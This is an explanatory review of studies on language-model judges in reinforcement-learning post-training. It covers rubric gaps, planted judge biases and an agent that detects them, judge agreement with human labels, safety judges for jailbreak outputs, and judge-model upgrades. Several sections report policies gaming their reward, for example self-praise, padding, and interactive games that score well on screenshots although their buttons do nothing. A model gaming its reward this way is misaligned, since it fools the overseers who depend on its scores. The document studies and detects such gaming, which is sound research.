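GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was almost the same for both judges, in both fields and at every stage of training. Training made the mistakes that the judges were already making more frequent. A labelled sample from the untrained policy could have shown what kinds of mistakes to expect, though not how common they would become.

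### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate is expensive because three frontier models must grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the ones it would write if it could see the rubric.

They first put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The same policy then assigns a probability to each of those answers twice, once with the rubric in view and once with only the user's prompt:

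gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The average gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are less likely without it. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Closing the gap is a sensible target only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and the panel graded them as good. With the rubric in view, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical prompts, compared with 0.25 without it, and this higher score lasted throughout training.

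In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, about when the panel's reward stopped rising. The training judge's reward didn't show this, since it peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run. Response length doesn't explain the pattern, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

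In these runs, however, stopping at the right moment improved panel reward only slightly. Across the three policy sizes in the medical GPT-4o-mini setting, choosing the checkpoint where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while choosing by the training judge's scores lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The method also requires access to the policy's token probabilities, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested it only with rubrics written for individual prompts.

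Another limitation of the gap is that it measures progress only towards what the rubric describes, and the rubric left out a lot. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but this does not show that the policy kept improving overall.

### When the judge is right about an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two reasons a rising grade may not mean better outputs. In a verifier failure, the judge credits a criterion that the output doesn't meet. In a rubric gap, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the criteria omit something that matters. A stronger judge model can fix only verifier failures.

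To look for rubric gaps, they had the panel compare the final policy from the medical GPT-OSS-120B run with the untrained policy, judging both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not. Both comparisons produced a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained policy without it.

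| Quality (1–7), graded without the rubric | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Factual correctness | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Relevance | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The make-up of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria about what an answer should avoid, such as errors and invented details. It's much easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it could mislead. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues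 describe this evidence as correlational because they didn't retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria.

Careful validation can miss a gap in the rubric. If a developer asks people to mark the same criteria as the judge, they work from the same incomplete list and can agree with the judge perfectly while the answers get worse. People have to judge answers as a whole, without the rubric, to expose the gap. Proposed remedies include Rubric Dropout and updating the rubric as the policy changes.

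The size of the gap depends on the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid, the overall rating given without a rubric fell only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.4. The overall rating also fell less with a better training judge. In the medical runs it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

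Even without a rubric, the prompt for these comparisons told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down padding, so it would naturally favour shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but not on which answer was better overall. Strictly speaking, their result is a disagreement between two judge prompts. The case for trusting the prompt without the rubric is that the trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more errors, which few users would want.

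### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias. Qwen3.5 27B scored each answer against a rubric, and a second prompt to the same model checked for one chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself or a certain layout. Answers with the feature received a bonus of 0.5, and the researchers used the score without the bonus as the reference.

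Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It never did in the other two, which were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these features were so rare in those tasks that the policy would have needed much longer to find them.

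Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step at which two signals had both crossed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. The start varied from step 68 to step 478, depending on how the feature related to good answers early in training. They measure this relationship with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

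| Dataset and planted bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of exploitation (step) | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

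Within each dataset, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more closely associated with success. One explanation is that as training makes good answers more common, the features they contain become more common too. There were only six runs, but if the pattern holds, the biases that the policy exploits first could be the ones that measuring agreement is least likely to reveal, because a bias towards something that good answers often contain would rarely cause a wrong grade in a validation sample.

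Once exploitation started, it usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, the feature's incidence increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3 4B produced only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 affected when exploitation began but hardly changed how fast it spread. Wang and colleagues attribute that speed to how hard the feature is to produce. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute, since it partly cancels the size of the bonus.

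The planted biases made the policies worse. Policies trained on VerInstruct scored 33.3 on a separate instruction-following benchmark without a planted bias, and between 23.7 and 27.3 with one. On HealthBench, the score was 47.4 without a bias and between 36.1 and 44.4 with one. But some of the policies trained with a bias showed little harm on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers. One that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 there, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bias.

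Wang and colleagues knew when exploitation began, so they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that is given only the step, prompt, answer, score and rubric, which a developer would have in a training log. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the policy has picked up, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which it became much more common. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average, while those of general-purpose coding agents working from the same logs were off by 33 to 70. Monitors that examined each step in isolation, where a shift in style is harder to recognise, missed exploitation altogether in three of the six runs.

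The detection comparison included only the six runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single, fairly obvious planted bias. Real judges may have many subtler ones at once, and Wang and colleagues leave mixtures of biases to future work.

### Accurate judges and useful judges

Raychev and colleagues had already found that a less accurate version of a judge trained a better policy than a more accurate version did. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found more such cases and suggest that tied rewards partly explain them.

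They kept the judge model fixed and compared two answer formats, marking each rubric criterion true or false and rating each from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen2.5 3B as the training judge. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons. They measured the training judges' accuracy separately, by comparing their verdicts on a fixed set of answers with the majority vote of three stronger models.

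| Training judge | Accuracy with ratings instead of true/false | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |

For both judges, the format that was usually more accurate usually trained the worse policy. But the trained policies differed by at most about three points out of 100, and several of the differences were within the variation between repeated runs.

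Tied rewards matter because GRPO learns only from score differences within a group. If all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Partial ties also lose information. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group with six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, where 15 of the 28 possible pairs (54%) are tied. The update will move the policy away from the two weak answers, but it can't favour the best of the six tied ones.

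A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't measure whether it provides a useful training signal. Suppose seven of eight answers are good and the judge passes all eight. It agrees with people on 87.5% of the answers but provides no training signal.

Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings that Zhang and colleagues examined, and reduced the number of fully tied groups in seven. But fewer ties can't fully explain the advantage of ratings, because ratings also reduced ties for Qwen2.5 3B, where they usually led to worse policies. Finer scores probably help only when the judge is good enough for the extra differences to be meaningful. They also let an overrated answer outscore a good one, which true/false grading limits. The comparisons use scores from the end of training, so they can't show whether ratings would keep their advantage in a longer run.

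Other format changes affected accuracy and training in the same direction. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, including ties, and were the most accurate in five of eight settings. A weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then give a verdict that fits it, which putting the verdict first would prevent. Asking the judge to check every criterion in one call saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and trained the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made Qwen2.5 3B more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Developers who switch to a single call therefore need to validate the judge again.

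Zhang and colleagues also used judges to choose among answers from a policy they didn't train. When the judges chose from four answers, GPT-OSS-120B scored the chosen one 7.8 points higher on average than a single answer. With 40 answers the gain was 17.2 points, with no sign of a downturn. According to the formula in Mroueh's analysis, choosing the best of 40 moves the output distribution by at most 2.7 nats, so this result is weak evidence about longer training runs, which can move a policy much further.

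### The reference judge is not a person

All of these results depend on how closely the reference judge's grades match people's. Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most useful check, comparing their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 individual criteria in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on the criteria that experts passed and on those they failed.

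| Judge | Role | Medical macro-F1 | Science macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Panel member | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Panel member | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Panel member | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The experts' labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge, but they don't show that the panel was clearly better than GPT-OSS-120B, which did about as well as the panel's members. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits from GPT-OSS-120B, and some of those rejections may have been the panel's own mistakes. The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies, so this check assumes that the panel's accuracy carries over to the trained policies' outputs.

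The reference can also be too similar to the judge under test. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B used the same rubric to produce the reference score and most of the training score. This isolates the planted bias well, but any bias the model already had affects both curves equally and so creates no gap between them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B graded the final policies and also cast one of the three votes that decided which verdicts counted as accurate. A training judge with similar preferences, which the smaller GPT-OSS-20B may well have, could look both more accurate and more useful than people would find it.

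When the two judges' scores diverge, at least one judge is wrong about the new outputs, and a developer has good reason to stop and look. When both scores rise, the policy may have improved, but because the judges can share errors, it may instead have found something that both overrate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the researchers could tell which had happened only by reading the outputs.

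## Labelled tests on new outputs: when agreement falls and when it holds

Human labels and answer keys are a more independent check on a judge than a reference judge is. Several studies have used them to test judges on outputs unlike those used to train or validate the judges, with mixed results. Agreement can be poor even when no policy has been trained against the judge, and it can hold after a long training run.

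### Grading newer models with an older judge

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge trained on older models' answers can grade newer models' answers. The labels came from the answer keys to about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems (DeepScaleR) and 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields (MMLU-Pro).

Nine open-weight models answered each question 20 times, and the researchers split the models into two groups by accuracy. On the maths problems, the weaker group was right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger group 42% to 50%. The weaker group represents older models and the stronger group newer ones, but release dates match this split only roughly. For example, Ministral 8B counts as older although it was released in October 2024, a month after Qwen 2.5 7B, which counts as newer.

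Each test item pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. The judge compares the pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The test sets for older and newer models use the same questions, so a difference in the judge's scores between them can't be due to harder questions.

The researchers fine-tuned three judge models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, on verdicts written by GPT-4o. They used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate correct verdicts, direct preference optimization (DPO) makes correct verdicts more likely relative to incorrect ones, and the third method combines both. In the table, the "old judge" learned from older models' answers and the "new judge" from newer models' answers. The ranges are in percentage points, come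 from the paper's raw scores and cover all three training methods. The maths ranges include all three judge models, but the MMLU-Pro ranges include only Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B.

| Measure | Definition | Maths | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Old judge's accuracy on newer answers minus its accuracy on older answers | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Gain from retraining | New judge's accuracy on newer answers minus the old judge's | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
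| Backward compatibility | New judge's accuracy on older answers minus the old judge's | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Question generalization | Accuracy on new questions minus accuracy on fresh answers to training questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every old judge did worse on newer answers, and every new judge beat its older counterpart on them. Ministral 8B with the combined method gained the most, although the paper's text attributes the largest gain to Mistral 24B. Supervised fine-tuning alone added at most two points. New judges also graded older answers about as well as the old judges did.

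New questions often lower a judge's score more than new models do. One fine-tuned Mistral 24B judge scored 81.3% on fresh answers to maths problems it had trained on, but 71.1% on new problems. The new problems were not much harder, since the same judge models without fine-tuning scored almost equally on both sets.

Singh and colleagues also tried continuing an old judge's training on newer answers, using DPO and the maths problems. On newer answers, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 3.3 points and Mistral 24B's by 0.7, and left Ministral 8B's unchanged. Retraining from scratch raised them by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points respectively. These raw scores don't support the paper's conclusion that continued training nearly removes the advantage of retraining from scratch for Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B. Continued training did narrow the accuracy gap between older and newer answers, but for these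 two models this was mostly because they got worse at grading the older ones.

### What carries over to prompted judges

The study also gives scores for the three judge models with a prompt and no fine-tuning. On maths, they scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on newer answers than on older ones, with an average drop of 3.5. The judges fine-tuned on older answers dropped 3.6 on average, so the drop doesn't seem to come mainly from training on outdated answers. Perhaps a stronger model's wrong answers are harder to tell from its right ones.

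A developer with a prompted judge should therefore expect a similar problem, although the evidence is thin. Without fine-tuning, the two 8B models scored between 28% and 34%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and results from models that can barely do the task are weak evidence about how a good judge would behave.

The benefit of retraining doesn't apply directly to a prompted judge, which has no training answers to replace. The closest equivalents are the worked examples in the prompt and the labelled outputs the developer used to adjust the wording. Singh and colleagues did not test whether prompts can overfit as fine-tuned judges do. If prompts can, agreement on those labelled outputs will be too high, and the developer should measure it on questions not used in writing the prompt.

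### Safety judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares human labels with those of four judges built to measure how often models comply with harmful requests. Four open-weight models received 100 harmful requests, either directly or through one of four automated methods for getting past refusals. People rated the outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether outputs were harmful.

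The paper describes three changes that could mislead a judge:

- **Attack shift.** Methods for getting past refusals can distort the text that a model produces.
- **Model shift.** Models differ in how they write, so a judge validated on one model may misread another.
- **Data shift.** Some harms are harder to recognise than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to spot than explicit violence.

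On a set balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, many of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% expected by chance. For direct requests, a judge built on Llama 2 13B was right on 45% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of outputs from Gemma 3 27B. Moving the threshold for calling an output harmful would not have helped much. Depending on the method used, the judge JailJudge had only a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful output from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one.

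However, people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This avoided labelling thousands of plain refusals, but it removed the easy cases from the test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are plain refusals, and a judge correctly clears all of them but gets only 55 of the other 100 right. It agrees with the human labels on 95.5% of all the outputs and 55% of the difficult ones. The near-chance results are therefore consistent with the high agreement reported in earlier validations, and they don't estimate a judge's accuracy on everything a model writes.

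The selection also makes it hard to tell how much the three shifts lowered accuracy. Direct requests involve no attack shift, yet for Llama 3.1 8B their outputs were among the hardest to judge. Differences between conditions are better evidence of the shifts' effects, because the selection rule was the same throughout. The 13-point difference between the two models' outputs suggests a model shift, but some conditions had as few as 105 labelled outputs before balancing, so part of the difference may be chance.

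By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 outputs that StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, although the paper prints the percentages the other way round. A method that generates many outputs and keeps any that a judge flags will eventually collect false alarms, even if the model never complies. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each method's reported success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful. After this correction, the method with the highest reported success rate in one comparison had the lowest.

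Using several judges did not solve the problem. When three of the judges all misjudged an output, the fourth usually misjudged it too. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

### Agreement after reinforcement learning

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agreement can survive training against a judge. The researchers trained models to answer factual questions with a single name or short phrase. Qwen2.5 72B, with the correct answer in its prompt, marked each reply right or wrong, and its verdict was the reward. The same judge also measured the trained models' accuracy, so if they had learned to exploit it, their accuracy scores would have been inflated too.

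To check for this, the researchers compared six judges with human labels on 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. The outputs came in equal numbers from two models and two sets of questions.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B (training judge) | 89% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95% |
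| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 96% |

The judges' only mistakes were rejecting answers that people had marked correct, and the training judge made fewer of these after training. Its true-positive rate rose from 80% (45 of 56) to 92% (59 of 64). The changing mix of right and wrong answers doesn't explain the higher agreement, because at the old true-positive rate agreement would have fallen to about 87%.

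This fits the theory, because the labelled sample contained no overrated answers that training could make more common. Training would also discourage correct answers in a form that the judge rejects, which could reduce false rejections. Yang and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to assess. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not used in training, improved by the same six points. This favours their explanation, but they tested neither explanation.

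With only 100 labels per stage, the rise from 89% to 95% could be chance, though a large fall in agreement is much less likely. The sample taken after training had only 36 wrong answers, so the judge could have accepted up to about 8% of wrong answers undetected.

### Agreement on more subjective outputs

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) checked a judge on longer and more subjective outputs. They trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful or agreement with their politics. The reward was Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how far each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side.

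The three researchers rated 150 responses without seeing the judge's scores. They compared each researcher's ratings with the average of the other two researchers' ratings, and compared the judge's ratings with the same averages.

| Setting | Human alpha | Judge alpha | Human rank correlation | Judge rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 0.723 | 0.680 | 0.734 | 0.755 |
| General advice | 0.796 | 0.640 | 0.806 | 0.849 |
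| Political questions | 0.767 | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.849 |
| All 150 responses | 0.807 | 0.786 | 0.822 | 0.831 |

Over all 150 responses, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but on general advice the judge's alpha was much lower than theirs. Combining the settings hides this because it widens the range of ratings, which raises alpha even if the raters are no better.

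In the advice setting, the judge ranked responses much as people did but rated them less harmful, averaging 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with the human average of 3.3. A developer could use such a judge to tell which of two models is more harmful, but a rule such as "block everything rated 3 or higher" would let through responses that people would rate 3 or higher.

Eshuijs and colleagues mainly use the difference in harmfulness between responses to two groups of users, and argue that a constant error in the judge's ratings cancels out. That holds only if the error is the same for both groups. Their check can't show whether it is, because 142 of the 150 responses were to users from one group.

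The study is only indirect evidence that agreement survives training. The researchers did not label a separate sample from before training, so they couldn't measure a change. The policies also trained on scores from the Llama judge, while people checked a different judge. The researchers compared the Llama judge only with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two models' scores were within one point of each other on just 12% of responses. The results do show that a judge not used in training can agree closely with people on the outputs of trained policies, at least after short runs of 600 prompts each.

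### A judge that could not see the failure

*CogEvol* (2026), a company report on models that write interactive teaching pages, describes a failure that arose because the judges rated screenshots. An educational game could score well even if its buttons did nothing. In one training run, games made up a third of the data, yet the model's game score fell by 12.1 points.

The researchers then added a program that opens each page in a browser and operates its controls. When they retrained from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule, the game score rose by 5.8 points. A larger model trained with the old reward had fallen 9.7 points on games in the screenshot judges' scores. When the researchers rescored it with the browser test included, the fall was 36 points.

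The label here is mostly the result of an automated test, and the improved models had trained on that test. Human testers provide some independent support, finding that the share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10% after the change and that failures to get into a page fell from 2 in 24 to 0 in 30. The samples are small, and they show that the pages improved but not how often the judge and people agreed on individual pages.

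People who labelled the same screenshots might also have missed the broken games. Human labels are a useful check on interactive outputs only if the labellers use the outputs themselves.

### What may separate the cases

| Study | Source of labels | Correct answer in the judge's prompt | Policy trained on this judge's grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Answer keys | No | No |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | People | No | No |
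| Yang and colleagues | People | Yes | Yes |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | People (the researchers) | No | No |
| *CogEvol* | Browser test, some human testing | No | Yes |

Short, checkable answers don't seem to be enough to prevent judging mistakes. Each maths problem had one correct answer, but judges that had to work out which solution was right still made many mistakes. The old judges lost an average of 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on maths, and Singh and colleagues suggest that newer answers cause more trouble on tasks that need more reasoning. The two question sets also differ in format and subject, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

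Including the correct answer in the prompt is a more plausible safeguard, because the judge then only has to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing. This is conjecture, since none of these studies ran the same judge on the same outputs with and without the correct answer. A detailed rubric does not give the same protection, since policies exploited judges that had one in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

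None of the studies varied how long a policy trained against its judge while measuring agreement with people. Yang and colleagues trained for eight passes over as many as 10,000 questions, with a weak KL penalty, and found no loss of agreement. Heavy training therefore doesn't always cause a loss, but their result doesn't show how much training a policy could do against a judge without the correct answer before agreement fell. The controlled comparison in *CogEvol* tested the effect of adding a browser test to the reward, not the effect of longer training. It is good evidence that a judge needs access to the behaviour it grades.

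Agreement figures also depend on which outputs are labelled. Labelling only flagged outputs made the safety judges look worse than they would on all outputs, and combining three settings made GPT-4.1 mini look better than it was on general advice. No study labelled both a random and a selected sample of the same outputs, so the size of the selection effect is unknown. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the same number of outputs from each model and question set before and after training, so their two agreement figures are comparable.

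## Rescoring the same outputs with a new judge model

When an old and a new judge model grade the same saved outputs with the same prompt, any difference in scores larger than the variation between repeated gradings by the same judge comes from the change of judge model.

That noise can be substantial even when the model version stays fixed and the temperature is 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models grade the same answers ten times each. On Arena-Hard comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini's flips mostly averaged out, and its top-ranked models were the same in all ten runs. For the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the pairs of runs. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the rates may differ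 elsewhere. A study comparing judge versions therefore needs each version to grade the outputs at least twice, to measure how much the grades vary between identical runs.

The parser that extracts the verdict also has to stay the same and keep working. In an early trial, Ayyagari's parser could not read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts, so he switched to an enforced output format. If a new judge model phrases its verdicts differently, a parsing failure can look like a change in judgment.

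### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang treat a judge version v as a function that turns an object x, such as a research proposal, into a score:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of x on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and b_v raises or lowers every total by the same amount. The function g_v converts totals into scores, and a higher total always gets a higher score. A new version can change w_v, b_v or g_v.

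If only b_v changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient but still ranks the objects in the same order. Zhang and Yang call this an origin change.

If the balance of the weights changes, some objects trade places, which is an order change. Suppose the old judge counts soundness and novelty equally, and the new one counts soundness twice as heavily:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
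|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

C drops from first place to joint last, and A and B no longer tie.

If g_v becomes nearly flat, the scores lose resolution because almost every object gets the same score, even if the model can still distinguish between them.

### Three open-weight upgrades

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades within families of open-weight models: Qwen 3.5 27B to Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, and Mistral-Small 3.1 24B to 3.2 24B. They ran fixed copies of the weights, so no provider could alter a model during the study. They registered their main analyses before collecting the scores.

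The judges graded machine-learning proposals derived from conference submissions. Human reviewers had scored the submissions' soundness and verified their flaws. Of the proposals, 48 served as anchors, with 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 that the paper calls natural. The other 300 formed the pool, but the pool figures below for Qwen and Gemma use only 220 of them. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, with 95% intervals in brackets. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

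| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old to new | Tied pairs on pool | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 1.88 to 3.17 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) | 0.73 to 0.24 | 86% | 59% |

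The newer Qwen judge was clearly more lenient than the older one, by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, although many developers expect newer judges to be harsher. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on the anchors, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the interval for its shift on the pool includes zero.

The distribution of Mistral's scores matters more than their average, which also moved. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. A pipeline that selects the best 30% of proposals would still return a list, but its tie-breaking rule would have chosen most of the entries. The new judge replaced 59% of the old selection, while picking 30% at random would replace 70% on average.

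Mistral-Small 3.2 still assessed the proposals and failed only at turning its assessments into scores. Its explanations were specific to each proposal, and the software parsed every reply. When a different prompt asked for a list of defects and no score, the model found more defects in flawed anchors than in clean ones, while its predecessor had found slightly fewer in flawed ones.

That failure depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature made little difference, but rewording the same rubric raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53. The old version's was 0.94 under the original wording. On 48 pieces of code, half with a planted bug, the same model used its scale normally, with its most common score making up 31% of the grades. It separated clean from buggy code almost as well as its predecessor, but was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient. Qwen, which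 had shifted consistently on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. A developer therefore can't test an upgrade on one task and assume the result holds for another.

Two versions might also disagree because one knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma versions the same factual notes with each proposal. The gap between old and new shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.16), and irrelevant notes in the same format shrank it by more. But the factual notes touched on only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had verified, so an expert's notes might have had a larger effect.

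### How much of the reordering is noise

The judges ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some proposals would have changed rank even if the judge model had stayed the same. Zhang and Yang measured this by having every version grade all the proposals a second time. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of proposal pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

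| Upgrade | τ, old judge twice | τ, new judge twice | τ, old against new | Top 30% that changed, old judge twice | Top 30% that changed, new judge twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 24% | 29% |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 24% | 11% |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 38% | 2.7% |

In all three families, the old and new versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself, so the upgrades reordered proposals. But noise accounts for much of the change in Qwen's top 30%. Regrading with the same Qwen version replaced 24% to 29% of the proposals in that group, and upgrading replaced 37%.

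Zhang and Yang report that turnover exceeded the same-version average by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Adding these figures to the averages implies that about 52% of the selection changed for Gemma and about 34% for Mistral, but their main results give 39% and 59%. If the lower Mistral figure is right, the upgrade changed less of the selection than regrading with the old version did.

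Turnover is a poor measure of the Mistral failure because a judge can give repeatable results without working. The new version looks stable, with 2.7% turnover, only because a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the same proposals from the same large tie every time.

### Why recalibration can repair a mean but not an order

Recalibration fits a function that converts old scores to the new judge's scale, so that archived scores can be compared with new ones. The function is normally monotone, meaning a higher old score never gets a lower converted score. Zhang and Yang prove that an exact monotone conversion exists if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. If the weights differ in any other way and the objects are varied enough, some pairs keep their order and others reverse, so no monotone function can reproduce the new scores.

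Of the three proposals above, A and B both had an old score of 6, so any conversion based only on the old score would give them the same result, but the new judge scores them a full point apart. A conversion could still get the average right by adding the same constant to every score.

Even the average gap was difficult to correct. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 anchors and required it to remove two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. The old Gemma had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so the slope was almost undetermined, and applying the fitted line made Gemma's average gap about 13.5 times as large. Lines fitted to 80 random proposals from the pool typically removed 81% of the average gap for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma.

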